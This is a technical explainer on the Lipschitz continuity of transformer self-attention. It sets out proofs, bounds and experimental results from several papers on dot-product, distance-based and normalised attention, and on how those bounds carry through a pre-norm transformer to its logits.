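The slope grows with the square of $s$ because the distance between the tokens affects both the weights and the values being averaged. When the other tokens are ten times as far apart, the same small change in the query changes the difference between their scores by ten times as much, so the weights shift from one token to the other over a tenth of the distance. The average also moves ten times as far when weight shifts from $-s$ to $s$.

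The output is an average of the tokens, so it stays between $-s$ and $s$. This is why the output in the last row is almost 100, not the 667 that extrapolating from the starting slope would give. With $s = 10$, the output goes from −9.5 to 9.5 as the first token moves from −0.3 to 0.3, and rises by only about another 0.5 as the token moves from 0.3 to 1. With $s = 100$, nearly all of the change happens between −0.03 and 0.03. The curve has no break at any finite $s$. Attention fails to be Lipschitz in the same way as $e^x$, whose slope is finite at every point but has no upper bound.

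### What the proof needs

The inputs must be unbounded, because the variance has a maximum on any bounded range.

The weights must also be non-zero. If $a = 0$, every token gets the weight $1/N$ and attention returns the mean, which is Lipschitz. When tokens are vectors, the variance becomes a covariance matrix, multiplied by the product of the key and query matrices, and the same argument applies. Kim and colleagues require every weight matrix to be non-zero. That isn't quite enough, since two non-zero matrices can have a product of zero and two heads can cancel each other out, but either would take an exact coincidence.

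Adding biases does not give self-attention a global Lipschitz constant. It only moves the point where the query is zero, from $x = 0$ to $x = -b/w$ for a scalar query $wx + b$. For vectors, Kim and colleagues show that such a point exists whenever the query matrix has full rank. Masking doesn't remove the problem either, because the token with the zero query can go in the last position, where nothing is masked.

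Dot-product self-attention has no global Lipschitz constant even for short sequences. The example above uses at most three tokens, and two would be enough. Luo and colleagues attribute the missing constant to an upper bound that grows with both the sequence length and the size of the inputs. A growing upper bound wouldn't prove the point, because it can grow while the quantity it bounds does not. The proof above works because it calculates an actual entry of the Jacobian.

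Kim and colleagues also checked the result numerically. They adjusted the inputs of a trained dot-product attention layer by gradient steps to maximize the Jacobian norm. The norm kept increasing for as long as they ran the search.

### Two multiplications

Softmax alone doesn't explain why self-attention has no global Lipschitz constant, because softmax has a Lipschitz constant of one half. Nair tested this bound by perturbing the attention scores that GPT-2 and Qwen3 (a more recent open model with 8 billion parameters) computed on 100 prompts from each of two question sets. The largest ratio of change in softmax output to change in scores was 0.4999 for GPT-2 and 0.4995 for Qwen3, so softmax in both models comes very close to the bound without exceeding it.

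Dot-product self-attention has no global Lipschitz constant because it multiplies queries by keys, then multiplies the resulting weights by the values, and these products involve quantities with no upper limit. Removing the first multiplication is not enough to fix this. In *Lipschitz Normalization for Self-Attention Layers with Application to Graph Neural Networks*, Dasoulas, Scaman and Virmaux (2021) consider a simpler attention whose query is a fixed learned vector, which makes the scores linear in the input. Their bound on the derivative still grows with the norm of the input vectors.

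This growth occurs even with two tokens. Let the fixed query be $(1, 0)$ and the tokens be $(0, s)$ and $(0, -s)$. Both scores are 0, so each token gets half the weight. Adding a small $\delta$ to the first entry of the first token raises its score by $\delta$ and its weight by about $\delta/4$, and lowers the other token's weight by the same amount. The second entry of the output then moves by about $s\delta/2$. The slope is $s/2$, which again grows without bound as $s$ increases, though in proportion to $s$ rather than $s^2$.

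### Attention based on distance

A known global Lipschitz constant guarantees that a small enough change to the input cannot change the top-scoring choice. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) describes how to build networks with this guarantee. Kim and colleagues wanted a constant for inverting residual blocks. A block $x + f(x)$ is invertible if the Lipschitz constant of $f$ is below 1, and fixed-point iteration then recovers the input from the output.

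They traced the failure to what happens at $x_i = 0$, where the weights are equal no matter where the other tokens lie. Their replacement, L2 self-attention, makes the score depend on distance:

$$P_{ij} \propto \exp\!\left(-\frac{\|q_i - k_j\|^2}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right).$$

Expanding the square gives $-\|q_i\|^2 + 2\,q_i \cdot k_j - \|k_j\|^2$. The first term is the same for every $j$, so it cancels in the softmax. The new score is therefore twice the old dot product minus the squared length of the key, which reduces the weight on distant tokens even when the query is zero.

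In the three-token example, with query and key weights of 1, the slope at the first position is now about 1.4 for $s = 1$ and almost exactly 1 for $s = 10$ and $s = 100$. The slope peaks at about 1.65, near $s = 1.3$. With $s = 10$, moving the first token from 0 to 0.1 moves its output from 0 to 0.1, because the two distant tokens get almost no attention weight.

The new score makes self-attention Lipschitz only if the query and key matrices are the same. Suppose the query weight is 2, the key weight is 1, and the two tokens are $s$ and $3s$. The first token's query is $2s$, and the keys are $s$ and $3s$, both at a distance of $s$ from it. The two attention weights are therefore equal, even when the tokens are far apart. Moving the second token changes the first position's output at a rate of $0.5 - s^2$, which is −99.5 for $s = 10$. Kim and colleagues prove that such arrangements exist for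 vectors whenever the key matrix has full rank and differs from the query matrix.

Tying the query and key matrices removes the problem, because each token's query is then identical to its own key. The distance between them is zero, which gives the token the highest possible score with itself, so distant tokens receive little weight by comparison. A token at distance $z$ (after projection and scaling) contributes roughly $z^2 e^{-z^2}$ to the variance, and this contribution decays quickly as $z$ grows.

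What can still raise the variance is the number of tokens, since many small weights add up. The worst case puts all the other tokens at the same moderate distance. Kim and colleagues find that the variance is then the number $c$ that solves

$$c\,e^{c+1} = N - 1.$$

This gives about 0.46 for three tokens, 4.4 for a thousand and 10.5 for a million. With the norms of the weight matrices left out, their bounds on the Lipschitz constant are

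$$4c + \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_k}} \ \ \text{in the ∞-norm}, \qquad \sqrt{\frac{N}{d_k}}\,(4c + 1) \ \ \text{in the 2-norm}.$$

The first is of order $\log N$ and the second of order $\sqrt N \log N$. Neither depends on how large the inputs are.

Kim and colleagues tested how loose the bounds are by searching for the inputs at which a one-dimensional version of the layer is steepest. For the ∞-norm, with between 100 and 1,000 tokens, the steepest slopes they found grew at nearly the same rate as the bound. For the 2-norm, the slopes seemed to grow only like $\log N$, so the factor $\sqrt N$ may be an artefact of the proof, but that search was harder and its results were scattered.

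### What the change cost in a language model

Kim and colleagues trained small transformers to predict the next character on the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of newspaper text. The models had hidden states of length 512 and used sequences of at most 288 characters. Replacing the dot product with a distance, without tying the query and key matrices, left the test loss nearly unchanged, but this change alone doesn't guarantee that attention has a global Lipschitz constant. Tying the matrices as well made the loss slightly worse. Widening the shared matrix to restore the original parameter count didn't help, so having fewer parameters doesn't fully explain the worse loss.

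One likely reason for the loss is that tying restricts what a head can do. The score is highest when the two projected vectors are equal, so at each position the head can never give another token more weight than the token at that position. The scores are also symmetric. Masking aside, "order" has the same score at the position of "refund" as "refund" has at the position of "order", whereas in ordinary attention one of these scores can be high and the other low.

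A third version divided the tied layer by the upper bound on its ∞-norm constant, which guaranteed that the residual block was invertible. This version performed worse, but adding layers made up for much of the difference. The table gives the test loss (lower is better) for all three kinds of model, trained with a fixed learning rate.

| Layers | Dot product | Distance, tied | Distance, tied and divided by the bound |
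|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.061 | 1.168 | 1.246 |
| 8 | 1.017 | 1.024 | 1.079 |
| 12 | did not train | 1.008 | 1.060 |
| 16 | did not train | 1.027 | 1.029 |

The dot-product model failed to train beyond 10 layers, while both of the others still trained at 18, the deepest that fitted on one graphics card. However, these runs used a fixed learning rate, which puts dot-product attention at a disadvantage because deep transformers normally train with a rate that rises and then falls. The tied model was about as fast as the dot-product model, taking 108 seconds per pass through the data with five layers, compared with 110. The models were tiny by present standards, so the results are weak evidence of how much tying would reduce a large language model's performance.

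Kim and colleagues also tested whether the missing constant matters in practice. They gave both kinds of attention inputs with one token at zero and the rest drawn at random, then tried to recover the inputs from the output of the residual block. This worked for distance-based attention once they scaled the attention update down far enough, but failed for dot-product attention with both random and trained weights. They chose inputs close to the bad case in the proof, so the experiment confirms that this case causes trouble but not that a working model ever encounters it.

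### Repairs by normalisation

Dasoulas and colleagues kept the dot product and divided all the scores in a head by the largest of three products, $uv$, $uw$ and $vw$, where $u$ is the Frobenius norm of the query matrix, $v$ is the length of the longest key and $w$ is the length of the longest value. They proved that the map from queries, keys and values to outputs then has a Lipschitz constant of at most about 10.6 for any sequence length, provided there are as many outputs as inputs. In the three-token example, the divisor is $\sqrt2\,s^2$, which exactly cancels the growth of the variance, and the slope is about 0.80 for every $s$.

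The drawback is that attention can no longer concentrate on a few tokens. After the division every score lies between −1 and 1, so the largest weight at a position is at most $e^2$, or about 7.4, times the smallest. Among a thousand tokens, no single token can get more than about 0.7 percent of the weight. Dasoulas and colleagues tested the method on graph neural networks but not on language. The limit matters less in graph networks because each node averages only over its neighbours. On one citation network, the method raised the accuracy of a 30-layer graph attention model from 29.5 to 69.3 percent, compared with 63.5 percent when they added residual connections instead.

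*LipsFormer* (Qi, Wang and colleagues, 2023) divides each query, key and value vector $u$ by $\sqrt{\|u\|^2 + \epsilon}$, where $\epsilon$ is a small constant, so that none is longer than 1. The query and key matrices can then differ. The values must be normalised too, for the same reason that fixed queries were not enough. Qi and colleagues point out that Swin-V2, an image model that normalises only queries and keys, still has no global Lipschitz constant.

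They aimed for stable training, and their image classifiers trained without the usual gradual increase in the learning rate. The guarantee limits steepness only weakly, because the bound on the 2-norm constant grows with $N^2$ and with $1/\sqrt\epsilon$. For 100 tokens, an $\epsilon$ of one millionth and all other factors equal to 1, the bound is about 20 million. Some of that steepness is real, because a vector near zero changes direction easily and normalisation magnifies the change. A layer with a global constant can therefore be much steeper at a particular input than one without. In the three-token example with the same $\epsilon$, the slope at the first position is about 1,000 for any $s$ of ordinary size, while unmodified dot-product attention has a slope of 67 at $s = 10$.

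Two later designs do without a global constant and control the inputs instead. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Constants* (2025) treats attention as a function of queries, keys and values. It bounds the Lipschitz constant by the length of the values multiplied by the length of the queries or the keys, whichever is longer, or by 1 if that product is less than 1. The bound therefore rises from 1 to 100 when the length of all these vectors rises from 1 to 10. In *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* (2026), each attention layer takes a small step. The maximum step size depends on the set the inputs come from, and the layer's constant is guaranteed to be at most 1 only on that set.

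## How steep attention is on bounded inputs

The proof that attention has no global Lipschitz constant uses inputs whose tokens are arbitrarily far apart. A transformer normalises its hidden states before attention, so its attention layers never receive such inputs. After RMSNorm, no vector is longer than $\sqrt d$ times the largest learned scaling factor. For Muse Glimmer, with $d = 6{,}656$, this limit would be about 82 if all the factors were 1. LayerNorm sets a similar limit, although its learned offset can lengthen the vectors somewhat. The limit, $R$, depends on the trained weights and not on the text.

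All inputs therefore lie in a ball of radius $R$. The ball is compact and convex, so attention has a finite Lipschitz constant on it. The remaining question is how large that constant is. The constants in this section are for attention as a function of the normalised vectors, so they do not include the slope of normalisation itself.

### A bound that grows with the square root of length

For one attention head and $N$ tokens, Castin and colleagues prove that the Lipschitz constant on the ball is at most

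$$\sqrt3\,\|W_V\|\,\sqrt{\|A\|^2R^4(4N+1)+N}, \qquad A = \frac{W_K^\top W_Q}{\sqrt{d_k}}.$$

Here $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$ are the query, key and value matrices, $d_k$ is the dimension of a query vector, and $\|\cdot\|$ is the operator norm. Distances between sequences are Euclidean, with the $N$ vectors of each sequence concatenated into one. No attention score can exceed $\|A\|R^2$ in absolute value.

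The proof starts from the same three terms as the calculation with one number per token. If each token $x_j$ moves by a small $\epsilon_j$, the output at position $i$ moves by

$$W_V\Big(\underbrace{\sum_j P_{ij}\,\epsilon_j}_{\text{value}} + \underbrace{\sum_j P_{ij}(x_j-m_i)\,(x_i^\top A^\top\epsilon_j)}_{\text{key}} + \underbrace{C_i A\,\epsilon_i}_{\text{query}}\Big),$$

where $m_i$ is the weighted average of the tokens at position $i$ and $C_i$ is their weighted covariance matrix. In a ball of radius $R$, the norm of $C_i$ is at most $R^2$. It reaches that value when two tokens sit at opposite points of the surface and share the weight equally. Over the whole sequence, the value term then contributes at most $\sqrt N$, the key term at most $\|A\|R^2\sqrt N$, and the query term at most $\|A\|R^2$.

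With $\|W_V\|$, $\|A\|$ and $R$ all equal to 1, the bound is about 39 for 100 tokens and 122 for 1,000. The published proof gives $N+1$ where the theorem has $4N+1$, which lowers these figures to 25 and 77. Castin and colleagues state the theorem for masked attention with $N+1$. In *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution*, Yudin, Kudriashov and colleagues (2025) propose the bound $\|W_V\|\,(1+2\|A\|R^2)\sqrt N$ as an improvement. It gives 30 and 95, which improves on the theorem as stated, but for long sequences it is worse than the $N+1$ version once $\|A\|R^2$ exceeds about 0.45. Adding the three limits above gives 21 and 64, lower than any of these. All of these bounds grow like $\sqrt N$ and differ only by constant factors.

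### One token that every position attends to

Some inputs really do reach that growth rate. Castin and colleagues construct them from the real eigenvalues of $A$. Suppose $A$ has a negative eigenvalue $-\gamma$ with unit eigenvector $u$. Put one token at $Ru$ and all the others at $-Ru$. Each of the others then has a score of $\gamma R^2$ with the lone token and $-\gamma R^2$ with everything else, so nearly all the attention goes to the lone token. When that token moves, $N-1$ outputs move with it. With $W_V$ equal to the identity matrix, the Lipschitz constant is at least

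$$\frac{\sqrt{N-1}}{1+(N-1)e^{-2\gamma R^2}}.$$

A second construction covers the case where a positive eigenvalue dominates, and there $\gamma$ is an eighth of that eigenvalue. The exponential in the denominator is negligible unless the sequence is extremely long. Castin and colleagues found that $\gamma R^2$ was between about 100 and 1,000 in BERT and GPT-2 on real text.

The upper and lower bounds match only in how they grow with $N$. Since $\|A\|$ is at least as large as $\gamma$, the product $\|A\|R^2$ is at least 100 in those models. With 100 tokens, $\|W_V\| = 1$, and both $\|A\|R^2$ and $\gamma R^2$ equal to 100, the true worst case could be anywhere between the lower bound of about 10 and the upper bound of about 3,500.

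The factor $\sqrt N$ is also less alarming than it looks, because it comes from counting outputs. If one token moves by $\delta$ and 99 outputs each move by $\delta$, the combined Euclidean change is about $10\,\delta$, although no single output has moved further than the token did. Someone who edits one hidden state and watches one position needs a different figure. The three terms limit the change at any one position to

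$$\|W_V\|\,(1+2\|A\|R^2)$$

times the size of the edit, whatever the length of the sequence. In a masked model, an edit at the last position changes only the last output of the layer, so the factor $\sqrt N$ cannot arise there at all. For this kind of edit, long prompts are not the problem. The possible steepness comes from $\|A\|R^2$, which may be in the hundreds.

### Very long sequences and very large inputs

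For a fixed radius $R$, the Lipschitz constant cannot grow like $\sqrt N$ indefinitely. Scores lie between $-\|A\|R^2$ and $\|A\|R^2$, so a single token's weight is at most $e^{2\|A\|R^2}/N$, and no token can receive most of the attention in a long enough sequence.

Castin and colleagues handle this case with a mean-field description, which treats the sequence as a distribution of tokens in space. They measure the distance between two distributions by how far the tokens of one have to travel to form the other (the 2-Wasserstein distance). The Lipschitz constant is then at most

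$$\|W_V\|\,(1+3\|A\|R^2)\,e^{2\|A\|R^2},$$

and this limit applies to sequences of every length. With all norms and $R$ equal to 1, it is about 30, already lower than the 39 that the other theorem gives for 100 tokens. But it is exponential in $R^2$. If $\|A\|R^2$ is 10, the limit is about 15 billion, and if it is 100, the limit has 90 digits.

A better proof could not remove the exponential, because Castin and colleagues show that the constant does grow like $\tfrac{\gamma}{2}R^2e^{\gamma R^2}$ when there are about $e^{2\gamma R^2}$ tokens and one of them lies apart from the rest. For $\gamma R^2 = 100$, this would take roughly $10^{87}$ tokens. The square-root bound is the relevant one at any length a computer can process.

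The paper's third result fixes the number of tokens and lets $R$ grow. For almost every arrangement of tokens, multiplying all of them by a larger and larger $R$ brings the local constant down to at most about $\|W_V\|\sqrt N$, which doesn't depend on $R$, rather than making it grow like $R^2$ as in the counterexample. Larger inputs widen the gaps between scores, so each position ends up giving all its weight to one token. The covariance then shrinks exponentially, much faster than $R^2$ grows, leaving only the value term.

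The exceptions are arrangements in which two tokens tie for the highest score at some position. These form a set of measure zero, so a randomly drawn input has probability zero of being one. The zero query in the counterexample produces such a tie. With the earlier tokens 0, 10 and −10, the slope at the first position is 67, and doubling all three tokens raises it to 267. If the first token is 0.5 instead of 0, the slope is 0.75, and doubling all three tokens lowers it to about two millionths.

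A path between hidden states may have to cross a tie even though ties have measure zero. The ties form boundaries between regions where different tokens get the most attention, so any path from a hidden state where "refund" gets the most attention to one where "order" does must cross a tie somewhere. The theorem also describes the limit of large $R$. At any finite $R$, near-ties are steep too, and they do not have measure zero. Castin and colleagues themselves call the large-radius picture oversimplified, since real attention usually puts weight on several tokens at once.

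### Measurements on BERT and GPT-2

Castin and colleagues measured how steep attention is on ordinary text. They used two pretrained versions of BERT, one unmasked and one masked, and GPT-2 both with its trained weights and with random ones. They cut *Alice in Wonderland* and a collection of news articles into sequences of 2 to 100 tokens, ten for every even length. They ran each sequence through the model, recorded the vectors that reached a chosen attention layer, and calculated that layer's local Lipschitz constant at those vectors.

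With 100 tokens and hidden states of length 768, the Jacobian $J$ has 76,800 rows and as many columns, or nearly six billion entries. Power iteration finds its operator norm without forming the full matrix. It starts with a random direction $v$, computes $J^\top Jv$, rescales the result to length 1 and repeats. Each round turns the vector further towards the direction that $J$ stretches most, and the length of $J^\top Jv$ before rescaling converges to the squared norm.

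On real text, the local Lipschitz constant grew roughly like $N^{1/4}$ for both versions of BERT and for the random GPT-2, at every layer and on both collections of text. Going from 2 to 100 tokens multiplies $N^{1/4}$ by about 2.7, while the worst-case growth rate, $\sqrt N$, increases by a factor of about 7.

Gradient ascent on the Lipschitz constant gave poor results, so Castin and colleagues also built inputs from their lower-bound constructions. On these inputs the constant grew like $\sqrt N$. For the two BERT models, the constructed tokens were about as long as real ones (15.5 and 21.5). For the randomly initialised GPT-2, the tokens had to be of length 100 to produce this growth, and with shorter tokens the constant grew more slowly. The model's real tokens had length 27.7, which is $\sqrt{768}$, as expected before training changes the normalisation factors.

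An input of realistic length can still be unrealistic. The construction for positive eigenvalues puts one token at $Ru$ and the others at $Ru/2$. RMSNorm could never produce that input, because any two of its outputs that point in the same direction have the same length. This is less clear for LayerNorm, which BERT and GPT-2 use, because it adds an offset. The constructed inputs show how fast the bound grows on a ball, but a normalised model cannot reach many of the points in that ball.

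In the pretrained GPT-2, by contrast, the constant could grow faster than $\sqrt N$ even on real text. This is consistent with the theorem, which holds $R$ fixed, because in this model the average length of the normalised vectors changed with sequence length. Castin and colleagues attribute this to GPT-2's learned position vectors, which the model adds to the token embeddings to mark word order.

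These models date from 2018 and 2019 and are tiny by current standards. The sequences also had at most 100 tokens, so the results are weak evidence about prompts of many thousands. If the constant kept growing as $N^{1/4}$, going from 100 to 10,000 tokens would multiply it by about 3, but the experiment does not test that. Nair's measurements include the more recent Qwen3, but they cover only softmax, without the multiplications that make attention steep.

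### Even, concentrated and divided attention

None of the bounds so far takes account of where the attention actually goes. This matters because of the Jacobian of softmax, $\text{diag}(p) - pp^\top$. Nair's proof that its norm never exceeds one half begins with the sum of the absolute entries in row $i$, which is

$$p_i(1-p_i) + \sum_{j\neq i} p_i p_j = 2p_i(1-p_i).$$

The absolute values of the entries in row $i$ of the softmax Jacobian sum to $2p_i(1-p_i)$, which is largest at $p_i = 1/2$, where it equals 1/2. The largest row sum is the matrix's operator norm in the ∞-norm. The matrix is symmetric, so the 1-norm gives the same value, and a standard inequality shows that no other $p$-norm gives a larger one.

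A limit of one half applies to every set of weights, but most sets are far below it. Yudin and colleagues prove a sharper statement for the 2-norm. If $p_{(1)}$ and $p_{(2)}$ are the largest and second-largest weights, then

$$p_{(2)} \;\le\; \|\text{diag}(p)-pp^\top\| \;\le\; p_{(1)}\,(1-p_{(1)}+p_{(2)}).$$

For the "please" position in the toy prompt, with weights of 44, 31 and 25 percent, the limits are 0.31 and 0.383, and the exact value is 0.375. Some other cases:

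| Attention weights at one position | Norm of the softmax Jacobian |
|---|---|
| All on one token | 0 |
| 90 percent on one token, 10 percent on another | 0.18 |
| 90 percent on one token, 1 percent on each of ten others | 0.099 |
| Half on each of two tokens | 0.5 |
| A third on each of three tokens | 0.33 |
| 1 percent on each of 100 tokens | 0.01 |

For a whole attention head, Yudin and colleagues derive the local bound

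$$\|J\| \le \|W_V\|\Big(\|P\| + 2\,\|X\|^2\,\|A\|\,\max_i \|\text{diag}(p_i)-p_ip_i^\top\|\Big),$$

where $P$ is the matrix of attention weights, $p_i$ is its $i$-th row, and $X$ is the matrix of input vectors. For the tokens 0, 10 and −10, the true norm is about 67. This bound gives 134, and the general bound of Castin and colleagues gives about 625. In the worst case the new bound is weaker, because $\|X\|^2$ can be as large as $NR^2$ and the bound then grows in proportion to $N$.

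Whether evenly spread attention is steep depends on how the tokens are arranged. The softmax Jacobian has a norm of only $1/N$ when the weights are equal, yet the first token in the counterexample spreads its attention evenly and the slope is enormous. With equal weights, $C_i$ is the ordinary covariance of the tokens, so the query term depends on how far they spread in any one direction. If all the tokens lie along one line, half at each end of the ball, the variance in that direction is $R^2$ however many tokens there are. If they are all perpendicular to one another, the variance in any direction is at most $R^2/N$, so evenly spread attention is safe when the tokens point in many different directions.

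When each position puts all its attention on one token, the covariance is zero at every position and the query and key terms vanish, because a small change in the query alters the scores but leaves the weight on the same token. Only the value term remains. It scales with $\|P\|$, which is 1 if every position attends to a different token and $\sqrt N$ if they all attend to the same one.

Attention can be steep when two tokens that are far apart both get substantial weight. If their weights are $p$ and $1-p$ and the distance between them is $D$, their variance is $p(1-p)D^2$, which peaks when the weights are equal. For tokens at opposite ends of the ball, $D$ is $2R$, and attention has to be very concentrated on one of them before the layer becomes smooth. With $\|A\|R^2 = 100$, the query term can be as large as 100 at equal weights, 36 when one token has 90 percent of the weight, 4 at 99 percent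 and 0.4 at 99.9 percent.

The steep region is short, however. With $R = 10$ and $\|A\| = 1$, moving the hidden state one unit in the most effective direction changes the gap between the two scores by 20. Raising one token's weight from 50 to 99 percent requires a gap of about 4.6, which takes a move of 0.23, or about 2 percent of $R$. Over that distance, the weighted average of the two tokens moves by 9.8, almost the whole radius. An attention head can therefore behave like a switch even on bounded inputs, with nearly constant output on either side of the steep region. How much this matters depends on how often real heads have two high-scoring tokens that are far apart.

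Yudin and colleagues tested their bound on vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and treat them as tokens. In a large image model given 5,000 photographs of 196 tokens each, the bound was much closer to the true norm than earlier bounds were. Their formula for softmax overestimated the exact value by 3.5 percent on average, compared with 85 percent for the formula based on row sums.

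They then tested whether the shape of the attention weights affects the steepness of a whole network. While fine-tuning an image classifier on a 100-category dataset, they added a penalty that pushes each row of attention weights towards either one token or an even spread. The norm of the model's Jacobian fell considerably. Accuracy on images with small changes designed to fool the classifier rose from 13.1 to 18.9 percent, while accuracy on unaltered images fell from 91.1 to 88.8 percent. A variant that favours an even spread over at least ten tokens raised accuracy on the altered images to 15.5 percent without lowering it on unaltered ones. However, this variant would need changes to work with masked attention, where the first few positions can attend to fewer than ten tokens. The penalty acts on attention, but fine-tuning can alter every weight in the network, so some of the drop in steepness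 may come from other layers.

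## From one attention layer to the model's output

The bounds so far treat attention as a function of normalised vectors, but an edit to a hidden state changes the residual stream. The edit then passes through a normalisation step and every later sublayer before it reaches the logits. In a pre-norm transformer, which normalises before each sublayer, the full map from the residual stream to the logits has a finite global Lipschitz constant, even though dot-product attention has none. However, this constant is so large that it barely limits how much an edit could change the logits.

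### Why the whole map is globally Lipschitz

The argument depends on the tiny number that programmers add to normalisation to avoid dividing by zero. With that number written as $\epsilon$, RMSNorm is

$$\text{norm}(x) = \gamma \odot \frac{x}{r}, \qquad r = \sqrt{\frac{|x|^2}{d} + \epsilon}.$$

For ordinary hidden states, $r$ is almost exactly the root-mean-square (RMS) size of the entries. If all the scaling factors in $\gamma$ are 1, the Jacobian is

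$$J = \frac1r\left(I - \frac{xx^\top}{d\,r^2}\right).$$

This multiplies a small step perpendicular to $x$ by $1/r$, and a step along $x$ by $\epsilon/r^3$, which is close to zero because normalisation discards length. The slope is highest at $x = 0$, where $r = \sqrt\epsilon$, so RMSNorm's global Lipschitz constant is $1/\sqrt\epsilon$ times the largest scaling factor. With $\epsilon = 0.00001$ and all scaling factors equal to 1, the constant is about 316.

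Emadi (2026) proves in *Exact Attention Sensitivity and the Geometry of Transformer Stability* that LayerNorm has the same limit. Kim and colleagues had already shown that LayerNorm is Lipschitz, with a loose bound in the ∞-norm. *Mitigating Transformer Overconfidence via Lipschitz Regularization* (2023) gives a constant that is larger by a factor of the number of entries in the vector. For 6,656 entries, that would be about 2.1 million instead of 316. Euclidean distances don't require this extra factor.

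Every normalised vector lies in a ball of fixed radius $R$, and attention has a finite Lipschitz constant on that ball. Normalisation followed by attention therefore has a finite constant over all possible hidden states, at most the product of the two constants. The same holds for the feed-forward sublayer. Each residual connection adds at most 1 to the constant of its sublayer, and the final normalisation and the unembedding matrix also have finite constants. The map from hidden states to outputs composes finitely many of these steps, so its constant is finite too.

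*A Limit Theory of Foundation Models* (2026) uses this argument for the two sublayers of a pre-norm transformer. For a complete layer, Emadi gives the bound

$$L_{\text{layer}} \le (1 + L_{\text{norm}}L_{\text{att}})(1 + L_{\text{norm}}L_{\text{ff}}),$$

where $L_{\text{att}}$ is attention's constant on the ball and $L_{\text{ff}}$ is the feed-forward constant. Emadi measures a change by the RMS size of the change at the worst-affected position, so the sequence length does not appear. In the Euclidean norm over all positions together, the bound on $L_{\text{att}}$ grows with the square root of the length, and fixing the context length keeps it finite.

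### How a model can lose the constant

If $\epsilon$ is zero, normalisation is not Lipschitz. Two hidden states of length $\delta$ that point in opposite directions are $2\delta$ apart, but RMSNorm sends them to points $2\sqrt d$ apart, however small $\delta$ is. For $d = 6{,}656$, that distance is about 163. Castin and colleagues write RMSNorm without $\epsilon$ and suggest bounding normalisation and attention together by applying their attention bound to vectors of length 1. This leaves out the slope of the normalisation step, which is unbounded near zero.

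LipsFormer is designed to be Lipschitz, but its bound grows with $1/\sqrt\epsilon$, so setting $\epsilon$ to zero would remove the guarantee. Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) point out in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* that LipsFormer's official code may do this when it normalises queries and keys.

The argument also fails if attention is applied to unnormalised hidden states. A post-norm transformer, like the original one, applies attention first and normalises the residual sum afterwards. *A Limit Theory of Foundation Models* notes that attention's derivatives can be unbounded in this arrangement. When such a model processes text, each layer after the first receives normalised vectors from the previous layer. But an edit to a hidden state between layers comes after that normalisation, so the edited vector can enter attention at any length. The three-token counterexample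 then applies directly, so the map from edited hidden states to logits has no global Lipschitz constant in a post-norm model.

### Gated feed-forward layers

Attention isn't the only component that needs bounded inputs. A SwiGLU layer computes

$$W_2\big(s(W_1x) \odot W_3x\big), \qquad s(u) = \frac{u}{1+e^{-u}}.$$

If $x$ is a single number and all the weights are 1, the output is $x^2/(1+e^{-x})$. For large positive $x$ this is nearly $x^2$, with a slope of about 20 at $x = 10$ and 200 at $x = 100$.

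A gated layer is not Lipschitz because its output grows too fast. The output of a Lipschitz function grows at most linearly with the size of its input, but doubling a large input roughly quadruples the output of a gated layer, except in directions where the gates are closed or the terms cancel. Attention outputs an average of the values, so its output does grow at most linearly. It is still not Lipschitz, because there is no bound on how abruptly that average can change as the input changes.

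On the ball of normalised vectors, a gated layer does have a finite constant. The slope of $s$ never exceeds about 1.1, and differentiating the product gives a limit of

$$2.1\,R\,\|W_1\|\,\|W_2\|\,\|W_3\|.$$

With $R = 82$ and all the norms equal to 1, this is about 172. It grows with $R$, whereas the corresponding limit for attention grows with $R^2$.

Papers that bound whole transformers tend to overlook this. *LAWS* (2026), which proposes a cache for neural-network inference, derives an end-to-end Lipschitz constant for a pre-norm transformer and treats SwiGLU as analogous to ReLU and GELU. Unlike those two functions, SwiGLU has a Lipschitz constant only for a specified $R$. Similarly, if the feed-forward layer is gated, $L_{\text{ff}}$ in Emadi's layer bound must be the constant on normalised inputs. Squaring the output of ReLU causes the same problem, and Newhouse and colleagues replaced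 that activation in their models to make the feed-forward layers Lipschitz.

### How little the constant promises

A residual sublayer whose update has constant $L$ contributes a factor of $1 + L$. A transformer with 24 layers has 48 such sublayers.

| Constant of each update | Factor per sublayer | Product over 48 sublayers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 97 |
| 1 | 2 | 280 trillion |
| 2 | 3 | about $8 \times 10^{22}$ |
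| 316 | 317 | about $10^{120}$ |

The last row combines the steepest slope of normalisation with a sublayer that has a constant of only 1.

For the third row, if the final normalisation has a slope of at most 316 and the unembedding has a constant of 2.80, as in the toy model, the whole map has a Lipschitz bound of about $7 \times 10^{25}$. But the final normalised vectors cannot be more than $2R$ apart, or 164 for $R = 82$, so no edit can move the logits by more than about 460. The Lipschitz bound improves on that limit only for edits shorter than about $10^{-23}$, far below the smallest change that single-precision arithmetic can record in an entry near 1, which is about $10^{-7}$.

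Multiplying the constants assumes that every effect of an edit reinforces every other. Emadi expands the product of the sublayers' Jacobians as

$$(I+J_1)(I+J_2)\cdots = I + \sum_k J_k + \text{(products of two or more)}.$$

For 48 sublayers, this has about 280 trillion terms. The bound of $3^{48}$ adds up the largest possible size of each term, but in a real network the terms can point in different directions and partly cancel.

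Even an exact global constant can be useless, as a simple network shows. Let each of 48 sublayers return its normalised input, so that $x$ becomes $x + \text{norm}(x)$, and let a final normalisation follow. Start from a hidden state with an RMS of 1. Its RMS grows to 2, then 3, and finally 49. A small edit perpendicular to the hidden state grows by the same ratios,

$$\frac21 \times \frac32 \times \cdots \times \frac{49}{48} = 49,$$

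and the final normalisation divides it by 49. The edit comes out the same size as it went in, so the local constant is about 1. At a hidden state of exactly zero, each sublayer multiplies the edit by 317 and the final normalisation multiplies it by another 316, which gives more than $10^{122}$. The product rule is exact there, but it describes a point that no ordinary text reaches.

Real hidden states don't all have an RMS near 1, so normalisation can also be fairly steep away from zero. The slope is about 49 when the entries have an RMS of 0.02, but only 0.1 when the RMS is 10. To know how much a particular edit matters, one has to measure the response at real hidden states.

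Softmax is one part of the calculation where the worst case is often close to reality. Emadi compares the largest change in any score with the total absolute change in the attention weights, and proves that the exact limit on their ratio at a given point is $\theta/T$, where $T$ is the temperature and

$$\theta(p) = 4\max_S\, p(S)\,(1-p(S)).$$

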